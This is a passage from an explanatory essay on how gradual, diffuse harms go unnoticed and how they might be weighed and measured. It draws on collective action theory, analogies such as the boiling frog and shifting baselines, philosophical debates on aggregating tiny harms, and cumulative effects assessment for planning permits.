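Elections let people judge the total effect of many policies, even if they never noticed the individual steps. A resident who can't name a single road scheme might still vote against a council because the city has become unpleasant. Campaigns can also expose a particular side effect. In 2005, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, seemed taken aback when a voter told him about a side effect of the target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead. But each voter gets only one vote to cover hundreds of issues,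 so the economy or a scandal can easily outweigh a diffuse harm.

Courts can examine a single issue in detail. In March 2019 a federal judge stopped the Arkansas work requirement, ruling that the US health secretary had not adequately considered whether it would cause people to lose coverage. In effect, the judge required the government to consider a good that it had left out. By then, 18,000 people had already lost their insurance. In July 2025, Congress passed a law to introduce similar requirements nationally.

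Courts usually require proof that a specific action broke a specific law, which is difficult when thousands of lawful actions each did a little of the damage. They have occasionally ruled on the combined damage, as a Canadian court did in *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021). Auditors and journalists face a similar difficulty because they have to know where to look. Outside pressure exposed five of the nine cases in which English hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists. Three of the trusts had been doing so for about three years or more.

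Repealing a policy helps most when the harm stops with the policy. The Arkansas requirement could end in a day, and people could apply for insurance again. A government can repeal its forestry rules just as quickly, but the soil may take generations to recover.

All of these remedies work better if the people who lose out organise. Lindblom thought this would often happen in the United States because people were free to form groups around almost any common interest. Six years later, the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why freedom to organise might not be enough. Suppose a change in the rules costs ten million people £3 a year each and gives five companies £4 million a year each, so that the country loses £10 million a year overall. Each company has good reason to pay for a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will spend an evening campaigning to save £3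 a year.

According to Olson, the problem would remain even if all ten million people understood the change and opposed it. One more campaigner would make almost no difference, and everyone would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they had helped. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Large groups overcome this mainly by compelling people to contribute, as when a union makes membership a condition of a job, or by offering members something that others don't get, such as cheap insurance.

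Repetition makes this worse. Five hundred changes like this one would cost each person £1,500 a year, which many people would think worth an evening's campaigning. But if the government makes the changes separately, there may never be a proposal that costs anyone more than £3 a year.

Olson's theory predicts that diffuse losers will organise less than one would expect from their numbers, but it allows that they sometimes will. Large environmental and consumer movements grew up in the United States soon after his book appeared, and in 1970 Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act despite opposition from industry. People sometimes campaign because they think it is right, and wealthy donors, lawyers or ambitious politicians may do much of the organising for everyone else. Campaigns need something to organise around, though, and a polluted river that catches fire attracts far more attention than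 a slight increase in fine particles across a whole country.

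## Why is gradual loss hard to notice, and which analogies describe it well?

People can't campaign against a loss they haven't noticed. Writers who worry about gradual loss usually describe it with an analogy. The familiar analogies differ in what they imply, though writers often treat them as interchangeable. Comparing a city's residents to frogs in slowly heated water is a claim about what the residents notice, while comparing the city to an aircraft losing its rivets is a claim about how the city will fail, and either claim could be right when the other is wrong.

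| Analogy | Claim about the loss | How it might apply to the road office |
|---|---|---|
| Death by a thousand cuts | Many small losses add up | Each widening removes ten trees, until hardly any are left |
| Rivets from a wing | Spare capacity absorbs the first losses, then something fails suddenly | The drains cope with each new strip of tarmac until a storm floods the centre |
| The boiling frog | People don't notice slow change | Residents get used to slightly more noise every year |
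| Shifting baselines | Each generation takes its own starting point as normal | People who grow up in the city think streets never have trees |
| Salami tactics | Someone wants the whole and takes it in slices | An official who wants a motorway gets it approved one junction at a time |
| The slippery slope | One step makes the next likelier | A wider road draws in traffic, which strengthens the case for widening the next one |

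### Cuts and rivets

"Death by a thousand cuts" refers to *lingchi*, a method of execution that China abolished in 1905. If small harms simply add up, the five-hundredth cut does as much damage as the first, and stopping halfway prevents half of the total damage.

The phrase "death by a thousand cuts" assumes that all the cuts land on one body and don't heal. Goods that partly recover between one measure and the next may settle at a slightly lower level, as in the earlier calculation with losses of a tenth of a per cent. A thousand small harms spread across a thousand streets might leave every street pleasant. The phrase also assumes that the cuts end in death, so it can make almost any list of complaints sound fatal.

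The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich introduced the rivet analogy in their book *Extinction* (1981). A passenger sees a man on a ladder prying rivets out of an aircraft's wing. The man explains that the airline can sell them for two dollars each, that the wing is stronger than it needs to be, and that he has already removed many without trouble. The rivets stand for species. The analogy describes a threshold, a level of accumulated pressure beyond which harm rises sharply.

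A record of safe removals is much less reassuring than the man thinks. Suppose the wing has 100 rivets, and the removal that makes it fail is equally likely to be any of the 100. The first removal then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the failure. After 40 safe removals, the chance for the next one is 1 in 60, and after 90 it is 1 in 10. Even with a 50 per cent chance that the rivets did nothing at all, the risk from the next removal would rise from 0.5 per cent at the start to about 0.9 per cent after 90 safe removals.

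Real systems often decline less suddenly than the wing. In a 2012 *Nature* review of two decades of biodiversity research, Bradley Cardinale and colleagues concluded that processes such as plant growth change slowly when the first species disappear and faster as more of them go. This is more like the hundred-goods example, where each step did more harm than the last, than a single catastrophic failure. Species also differ much more than rivets do, so some losses matter a great deal more than others. Spare capacity can also be excessive, as in the example with four food inspections, where removing the first one was a good idea.

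### What happened to the frogs

In the usual story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that slowly heats up stays until it dies. Al Gore has applied the story to climate change, libertarians to civil liberties, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh to AI.

The boiling frog story goes back to real experiments. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. A frog without a brain stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25°C. Three years later, Heinzmann reported that a normal frog would stay if the water was heated slowly enough, in his case from about 21°C to 37.5°C over 90 minutes.

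Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly in 1875. In two of his experiments it warmed by roughly 0.1°C a minute for well over two hours, and the frogs stayed in it until they stopped breathing, at about 37°C or 38°C. In another, he turned up the flame partway through, and the frog became agitated and tried to get out. In 1888 the American biologist William Sedgwick argued that different heating rates explained the conflicting results.

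Modern biologists reject the boiling frog story. A frog dropped into boiling water would die rather than jump out, according to the Harvard biologist Douglas Melton. The zoologist Victor Hutchison described experiments in which the water warmed by about 1°C a minute, and the frogs became increasingly active and eventually jumped out if they could. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo heated bullfrogs in a dry container at between 0.17°C and 0.87°C a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and the heating rate made no difference, but eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died.

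So a healthy frog that can escape generally will. The slowest heating in São Paulo was about as slow as Heinzmann's, which counts against his result, although the species and container were different. None of these modern tests heated frogs quite as slowly as Fratscher did, so they don't directly contradict what he reported. Frogs are also poor evidence about people, who can measure temperature and learn from older generations what conditions used to be like.

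### Forgetting what used to be normal

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the idea of shifting baselines. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks. He contrasted these baselines with the experience of a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s had been annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

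Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. In their 2005 study, the oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Older people have had longer to see losses, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also suggests that the younger fishers hadn't learned the full extent of the loss from the older ones.

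People can also lose track of change within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues examined whether the same unusual temperature still drew comments in places that had already had several years of it. Using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from across the continental United States between 2014 and 2016, they counted how many posts in each county mentioned the weather each week. They then compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Unusually cold weeks in cold seasons drew extra comments, as did unusually hot weeks in hot, humid conditions.

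After about five years in a row, cold that would have been remarkable in the 1980s no longer prompted extra posts about the weather. The effect of unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise. People seemed to be comparing the weather with what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, which suggests that people had stopped talking about the temperatures but had not adapted to them.

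A moving baseline can hide almost any amount of steady change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with conditions five years earlier. Every year will seem 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when it is 4°C warmer than at the start. Someone who compared each year with 30 years earlier would see a difference of 1.5°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a future with very high emissions, temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would consider normal. On average, 26 per cent of years would seem cooler than normal.

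This is good evidence of what people remark on, but weaker evidence of what they know. Someone who knows that summers have got hotter may not post about a fifth hot summer because it is no longer news. The data also cover only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that floods, storms and fires may be harder to get used to.

The idea of shifting baselines can wrongly suggest that the oldest memory is the correct standard. A fish stock that was plentiful in one scientist's youth may already have been depleted by then, or may have been unusually large. Choosing a baseline for an assessment is a separate problem. People also forget improvements. For example, few patients in England now compare their wait for an operation with the 18-month limit that applied in 2000.

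### Slices and slopes

Salami tactics require someone who intends to take the whole of something by taking a little at a time. Historians usually credit the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader who took control of Hungary in the late 1940s by removing his rivals gradually. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a child must have invented the method. In his example, a child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon has to be called back from swimming out of sight.

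If someone has such a plan, it makes sense to fight over the first slice, because the dispute is about everything that will follow. But a series of small losses looks much the same whether or not anyone planned it. Accusing the road office's engineers of a secret plan against trees would be unfair, and replacing them would achieve little, because their successors would have the same objective.

A slippery slope does not require such a plan. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh uses the term for cases where one decision makes a later, less welcome decision more likely, and describes several ways this can happen. The first step may make the second cheaper. A town that would never buy street cameras to recognise faces might add the software to cameras it already owns. The first step may also change attitudes, since people often take a law as evidence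 that what it allows is acceptable. Or each step may be too small for people to bother resisting, as in the frog analogy.

These mechanisms explain why someone might reasonably oppose a first step that is harmless in itself, but they don't show that the later steps will follow. If there are ten further steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent. Somebody who predicts the whole sequence therefore needs to say what connects the steps and how strong each connection is. For road widening, induced traffic is a plausible connection.

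### Do people accept gradual wrongdoing?

Well-known experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show that people overlook misconduct if it develops slowly. The paper called this a slippery-slope effect, but the boiling frog is a closer analogy because the effect concerns whether observers object.

In the first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve somebody else's estimates of the amount. Approving an estimate meant signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned more for approving higher estimates, but risked a penalty if a random check found that one was badly wrong. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they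 reached the same level. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The group with the gradual increase approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for the group with the sudden jump.

This result is no longer reliable. Max Bazerman took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original findings. In February 2025 he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data in their joint papers. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

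Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of fraud. She denies any misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). The four studies that first raised suspicion appeared between 2012 and 2020 (Behavioral Scientist, *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*), so they did not include the penny-jar experiments. The failed replication is enough reason not to rely on those experiments, whether or not the allegations about the other papers are true.

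Gradual change may still make misconduct easier to accept. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites research on people's own behaviour, rather than their judgements of others, which suggests that people more easily stop applying their moral standards to themselves when change is gradual. But the penny-jar evidence is too weak to support the claim that regulators or auditors will miss a slow decline in standards.

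### When a problem gets rarer

Getting used to a situation tends to make people underestimate how bad it has become, but sometimes they overestimate it instead. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

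The first study analysed data from only 21 students, but six more studies supported it. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not stop the effect, and neither did paying them to be consistent. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, participants decided whether to allow proposed scientific experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

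A city that has nearly stopped felling trees might see as many protests about felling as before, because residents now object to losses they would once have ignored. These higher standards may be a good thing, but they also mean that a general feeling of decline is weak evidence that things are getting worse.

Two of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues are directly relevant to gradual loss. In one, they made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and people became less willing to call a dot blue. Similarly, people may consider a fairly noisy street quiet once most streets are very noisy, which fits what Moore and colleagues found about the weather. The other study compared a sudden drop in the number of blue dots with a gradual one, and people's judgements of which dots were blue shifted in both cases. So people might also get used to a sudden loss if it lasts long enough.

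This may not apply to every kind of watchfulness, because people who search for rare things often miss them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on visual search finds that observers become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. An inspector who almost never finds a contaminated batch might start to flag clean batches, or might miss contaminated ones. These experiments also took place in a laboratory, whereas a resident who wonders whether a street has changed can look at old photographs.

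### Turning a curve into a yes or no

How a record is drawn can also make slow change easier to see. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people one of two kinds of graph about a fictional town with cold winters. One kind gave the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. The other showed only whether the town's lake froze each year. The trends were equally strong in both.

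Among 766 people, those who saw the lake graphs rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graphs. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. A second experiment used records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, with averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

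Part of the reason seems to be that the lake graphs make a steady trend look like a sudden break. In a third experiment, 73 per cent of people who saw a lake graph thought it contained a sudden change, compared with 56 per cent for the temperature graphs, though neither kind contained one. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a slow rise is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. If a lake freezes in most winters and later in hardly any, it looks as if something switched. A statistical model for finding sudden changes also detected one where there was none.

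The lake graphs therefore work partly by giving people a false impression. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible, which seems sensible. Their experiments don't show whether people would act differently, or whether the effect would last if they saw such graphs every year. People may also care more about ice skating than about a number, but changing the labels from "froze" and "did not freeze" to plain temperature ranges made little difference when the trend was clear.

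A city could use the same idea for its unmeasured goods. It could report how many neighbourhoods no longer had a park within ten minutes' walk, instead of reporting that average tree cover had fallen from 18.2 to 17.9 per cent. But the choice of ten minutes would matter, because the count would not change if a neighbourhood's nearest park went from two minutes away to nine. And if officials' careers depended on the figure, they might concentrate on neighbourhoods just over the limit, much as English hospitals hurried to move patients out of the emergency department just before four hours.

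### Questions for any analogy

Before choosing an analogy, it helps to ask whether the loss is additive, whether it has a threshold, and whether anyone can reverse it, intends it, or would notice it. The answers can differ even within a single case, as they do for the spruce forests of Prussia and Saxony.

For the villagers, the loss was roughly additive, because each hectare that foresters cleared left them one less to use. The timber declined later, over generations, so a wing coming off is not a close analogy, although a storm could flatten a weakened stand in one night. The planting was much easier to reverse than the damage to the soil.

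Salami tactics are also a poor description, because nobody intended to ruin the soil and the officials replaced the old woods openly. The villagers must have noticed what they had lost, but a forester could have spent a whole career among the first planting and seen only healthy trees. For the foresters, shifting baselines is probably the best of the six analogies.

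## How should tiny harms to many people be weighed?

Someone who has noticed a gradual loss still has to decide how much it matters. If a road scheme delays a thousand people by two seconds each, an official could count that as 33 minutes of harm or as no harm at all. Over hundreds of schemes, this choice makes a large difference to the total harm counted.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that ignoring tiny harms to many people is a serious mistake. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns the switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before,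 but no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, none of these "Harmless Torturers" would be acting wrongly, which Parfit thought absurd. He offered two explanations of why they act wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts as much suffering as before but spreads it over a thousand people. The second is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

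Parfit believed imperceptible harms exist, but he preferred to rely on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. He imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once, knowing nobody will feel the difference and nobody else will press it. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed.

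The second explanation applies to people who know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. An agency that cannot know what other agencies are doing might therefore escape blame, although the harm would be just as great. The road office has no such excuse, because most of the other acts in the set are its own.

Parfit showed that dividing the total harm equally among everyone who contributed to it can lead to bad choices. Suppose five people could join a mission to save 100 miners, although four would be enough, and the fifth could save ten other people alone. The fifth person's equal share of the credit for joining would be 20 lives, so joining would look better than saving the ten, even though the ten would then die needlessly.

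Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny risks that people run many times. Suppose each important part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such parts in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

Parfit thought ordinary morality worked best in small communities, where anyone who did great harm usually gave somebody good reason to complain. Today a person can do great harm without giving anyone grounds for a serious complaint. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised this problem about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly had slight, painless effects on many people besides those they killed or made ill.

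### The twenty-fifth chicken

Shelly Kagan (2011) argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* that one can condemn such acts for their own expected effects, without appealing to sets of acts. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which leads a farm to raise and kill another 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore that 1/25 × 25, or one, more chicken is raised and killed. The result is the same for any crate size.

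Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If exactly 150 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the sixth order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have changed the number of orders, because 66 purchases would also have led to two. Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken could buy one without adding to the expected suffering.

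Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know enough about their situation to make the average effect a misleading estimate of the expected effect of one purchase. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. One purchase would have an expected effect of one shirt only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000, and the real chance is far lower.

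We can estimate how much lower. The table assumes that monthly sales follow a bell curve.

| Average sales | Standard deviation | Expected extra shirts printed per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 500 | 0.00000006 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 0.18 |
| 18,000 | 500 | 4 |

The first row fits Richard's business and supports Budolfson, but the result depends heavily on how much sales vary and how close they are to the threshold. When sales are usually near 18,000, one purchase has a much larger expected effect than the average.

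Large food companies may be more like the first row. Julia Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, notes that the American company Tyson produced about 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013. If it cut production only after a 5 per cent fall in monthly sales, the threshold would be about 8 million chickens. A fall that large is much less likely than a small one, so one customer's chance of triggering the cut would be far below 1 in 8 million. Nefsky adds that the company might respond to lower sales partly by advertising or finding new buyers, and so cut production by less than sales had fallen.

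Repeating a small act doesn't always help either. Someone who gives up four chickens a month for 60 years buys 2,880 fewer, but a company that reviews each month's sales separately never sees a difference of more than four. Whether one person's small acts add up therefore depends on whether the effects of earlier acts remain when later ones occur, as they do when someone smokes for years or cuts down a wood tree by tree.

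Buffers are a weaker excuse for optimisers than for individual shoppers. One of Richard's customers can reasonably ignore the threshold, but a marketing department that keeps looking for ways to sell more shirts may well push sales past it. Likewise, a road office whose first hundred schemes are too small to overload the drains may well overload them if it keeps adding more.

### When nobody can find the trigger

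Kagan's argument works only if some act triggers the harm. In a 2011 paper, Nefsky denied that every case of collective harm has a sharp trigger, although she accepted that most cases involving food purchases do. With overfishing, there might be no particular fish whose capture turns a healthy stock into a depleted one, just as there seems to be no particular grain whose removal means that a heap of sand is no longer a heap.

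Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that such cases are misdescribed. If a thousand catches together do harm, either many of them each do a little or a few do a lot. The average catch has about the same expected harm either way.

Pain is harder, because it seems odd to say that someone's pain has got worse if they can't feel any difference. In response, Kagan imagines asking a victim "are you in pain?" at every setting of the torture machine. The answer is "no" at zero and "yes" at 1,000, so it must change somewhere, and at least one turn of the switch must change how the victim feels. The victim might miss the change when comparing neighbouring settings but notice it when comparing each with no current. People who compare this year only with last year may miss a slow decline for a similar reason.

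Mattias Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that there is a threshold in every such case, because the leading theories of vagueness imply one. But the victim may not be able to perceive the threshold, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it might do no harm that matters.

Most of the losses that worry critics of optimisation can be identified without solving this puzzle. A council can count trees and measure noise even if no resident would notice one more small change. The puzzle does show, however, that people's failure to notice a change doesn't prove that nothing happened.

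Some people look for reasons to act that don't depend on making a difference, such as that refusing factory-farmed meat expresses concern for animals. Nefsky doubts that this is enough. Someone who cares about animals and orders chicken only because they justifiably believe it will do no harm doesn't seem to show disregard for them. Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that any solution has to start with what an act contributes to the outcome, and that other moral considerations can build on that.

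### One notch at a time

A single person can face a similar problem. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by Warren Quinn, describes someone wearing a device that delivers electric current at 1,001 settings, from zero to 1,000. Each week the wearer can try out the settings before deciding whether to go up one in return for money. The wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. At the top setting, though, the wearer would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn thought most people resembled the self-torturer in some way. For example, one more bite of food makes no visible difference to anyone's weight, but many bites do.

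If tiny increases in pain are real, the solution could simply be to account for them better. Suppose each step pays £10,000, and the pain at setting *n* is as bad as losing £20 × *n*².

| Setting | Total payments | Cost of the pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | £2.5 million | £1.25 million | £1.25 million |
| 500 | £5 million | £5 million | 0 |
| 1,000 | £10 million | £20 million | −£10 million |

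The first step does only £20 worth of harm, but the harm of each step grows until it reaches £10,000 at around setting 250. That is the best place to stop. Someone who counts every imperceptible increase as zero harm will go all the way to 1,000.

Comparing each setting with the starting point is safer, but it isn't enough. At setting 400, the person is still £800,000 better off than at the start, so this test would allow another step. It rules out another step only at 500, when the whole gain is gone. A council that asks only whether the city is better than it was twenty years ago could waste its gains in the same way. It also needs to ask whether the latest scheme made the city better or worse.

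Quinn's puzzle is harder than this example because his self-torturer really prefers every next setting with its payment, however many steps came before, and no accounting error explains that preference. Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* points out that the standard theory of instrumental rationality forbids this, since the self-torturer would have to turn down something he still prefers. White therefore considers when it is rational to abandon an earlier plan.

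According to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argued that a good solution should always recommend going up a setting if that is the person's only choice, but should allow or require them to stop at some point in a series of choices. The same step could then be right by itself but wrong as part of a series. If so, a council that approves a single road widening isn't committed to approving an identical one as the 251st in a programme.

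### Can enough headaches outweigh a death?

Someone can agree that small harms count and still deny that any number of them could outweigh a very serious one. Alastair Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argued that most people's own judgements imply that they could:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average.
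2. It is better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. Therefore it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have such headaches.

The conclusion follows if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second premise seems plausible because people accept small risks of death for minor benefits whenever they take an unnecessary drive. Norcross (1997) also discusses speed limits in *Comparing Harms*. A lower limit would save lives, but most people think it acceptable to allow faster driving for convenience.

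One reply is that a driver runs the risk and also gets the benefit, and nobody knows beforehand who will die. If we leave a particular person to die so that others can avoid headaches, that person suffers all the harm and gets nothing. Even if Norcross is right about which outcome is better, it might still be wrong to refuse the rescue.

T. M. Scanlon defended the opposing view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a man named Jones has an accident at a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, but waiting until the match ends would leave him in agony for an hour. Scanlon thought we should rescue him immediately, however many millions are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could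 reasonably reject. The objections have to come from individuals, and no individual experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Jones can therefore object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match.

The philosopher Hart points out that if we add everything up, enough people with fleeting itches could also outweigh Jones. But if we never combine people's claims, it is hard to explain why we should save five lives rather than one. Scanlon answered that an additional person can break a tie between equally serious claims. Zhang argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) that this answer fails, but that reasoning about individuals can still justify considering the number of people on each side in some conflicts and not in others.

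Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a middle position of this kind. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle fits both judgements. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* explains that a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Under this principle, we should add up only those claims that are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. Mann (2026), who defends and develops this approach, gives the example that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death.

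Over a series of choices, the middle position can lead to an outcome that it forbids as a direct choice. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Avoiding death has a strength of 100, avoiding the loss of a hand 12, and avoiding a broken finger 1.5. We should then save ten hands rather than one life (120 against 100), and prevent 100 broken fingers rather than save ten hands (150 against 120). But we should save one life rather than prevent any number of broken fingers, because 1.5 is less than a tenth of 100. An official who made the first two trades in turn would give up a life to prevent 100 broken fingers.

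### Adding up one person's losses

Refusing to add trivial harms together can also let them accumulate. Suppose a city adopts 200 measures, each of which saves one person from paralysis but deprives a million residents of one minute of sleep a night. A minute of sleep is trivial compared with paralysis, so both Scanlon's view and Voorhoeve's seem to support every measure. Once all 200 are in place, each of the million residents loses three hours and twenty minutes of sleep a night.

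Neither view has to lead to this result. Both limit how far we can add up losses that fall on *different* people, but here the same people lose sleep each time. If the city considers the 200 measures together, each of a million residents can object to losing more than three hours of sleep a night. That loss is plausibly serious enough to be weighed against paralysis. Scanlon's theory also tests general principles rather than single acts, so residents can object to the total effect that permitting such measures would have on them.

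Adding up all the harms would avoid this problem, provided that nobody rounded each minute down to zero. But it might also require the city to reject the first measure and let someone become paralysed so that a million people could each keep one minute of sleep, which many people would find unacceptable.

Assessing each person's total burden seems a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't settle every case. If each of the 200 measures affected a different million people, nobody would lose more than a minute. Norcross would still add these losses together, while Scanlon would see no serious complaint. Each person's total should also include their gains from other measures, which for some people may offset the losses. An average across people is not enough, because somebody who lives beside the new airport may lose much more sleep than everyone else.

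Officials also have to record the small losses. If each agency discards any effect below a certain size, as legal tests of significance can encourage, nobody will have the figures needed to calculate a resident's total loss.

A limit on the total also favours whichever measures come first. Suppose the city decides that nobody should lose more than 30 minutes of sleep a night. The first 30 measures would use up the allowance, and the city would have to reject the 31st even if it would save ten people from paralysis and each earlier measure saved only one. The city would do better to replace an earlier measure with the new one.

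## How can the total effect of many separate decisions be measured?

A city that wants to limit how much sleep its residents lose has to work out what all its measures do together. Planners call this kind of work cumulative effects assessment. It usually has six steps:

1. Choose the good to protect.
2. Decide how large an area and how long a period to consider.
3. Choose a baseline.
4. List the past, present and foreseeable pressures on the good.
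5. Work out how those pressures combine.
6. Compare the total with a limit.

To measure the total effect of many separate decisions, an assessor starts with the good being affected and lists everything that affects it, whoever is responsible, rather than starting with a single project and listing what it will affect.

### Forty permits

Suppose a valley has 100 square kilometres of woodland where a rare bird breeds, and ecologists think the bird can safely lose at most 25 per cent of it. Over the years, companies apply for 40 permits, each to clear one square kilometre. An official considers each application separately and treats any loss below 5 per cent as insignificant. The official approves all 40, and the bird loses 40 per cent of its habitat. An official who kept a running total would have approved 25 permits and refused the 26th.

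Keeping a total doesn't help if the baseline moves, as it would if officials reviewed the woodland after every ten permits and compared it with its state at the previous review.

| Permits | Woodland left (sq km) | Loss since the previous review | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 11–20 | 80 | 11.1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 21–30 | 70 | 12.5 per cent | 30 per cent |
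| 31–40 | 60 | 14.3 per cent | 40 per cent |

No review finds a loss of even 15 per cent, so the officials never discover that they have passed the limit. Shifting baselines can cause this mistake unnoticed, but officials may also choose to measure from the present. Today's woodland is easy to measure, and a company that wants a permit can fairly say that it did not cause the earlier losses. Who caused those losses matters when assigning blame, but it does not change how much woodland the bird has left.

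The present is the right baseline for estimating what the next permit will change, but not for judging the total effect of all the permits. An older baseline can also be arbitrary. If ecologists know that the bird needs 75 square kilometres of habitat, officials can avoid much of the argument over baselines by setting the limit as an amount of habitat that must remain.

The other steps can go wrong too. If officials choose to protect "woodland" rather than breeding habitat, a company could replace old trees with a plantation without changing the total. If they draw the boundary around a region with 1,000 square kilometres of woodland, the same forty permits would remove only 4 per cent of it. If four agencies issue ten permits each and list only their own, each agency's records would show a loss of 10 per cent.

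The list should also include likely future projects, because a company that applies to drill one well may be planning ten more. Effects can also reach beyond the cleared land. If each clearing drives the birds from another square kilometre around it, the 13th permit breaks the limit. If companies reuse old clearings, more than 25 permits could fit within the limit. Without a limit to compare the total with, an official who measures it correctly will know that the bird has lost 40 per cent of its habitat, but may still have no grounds for refusing the next permit.

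### When nothing plus nothing is something

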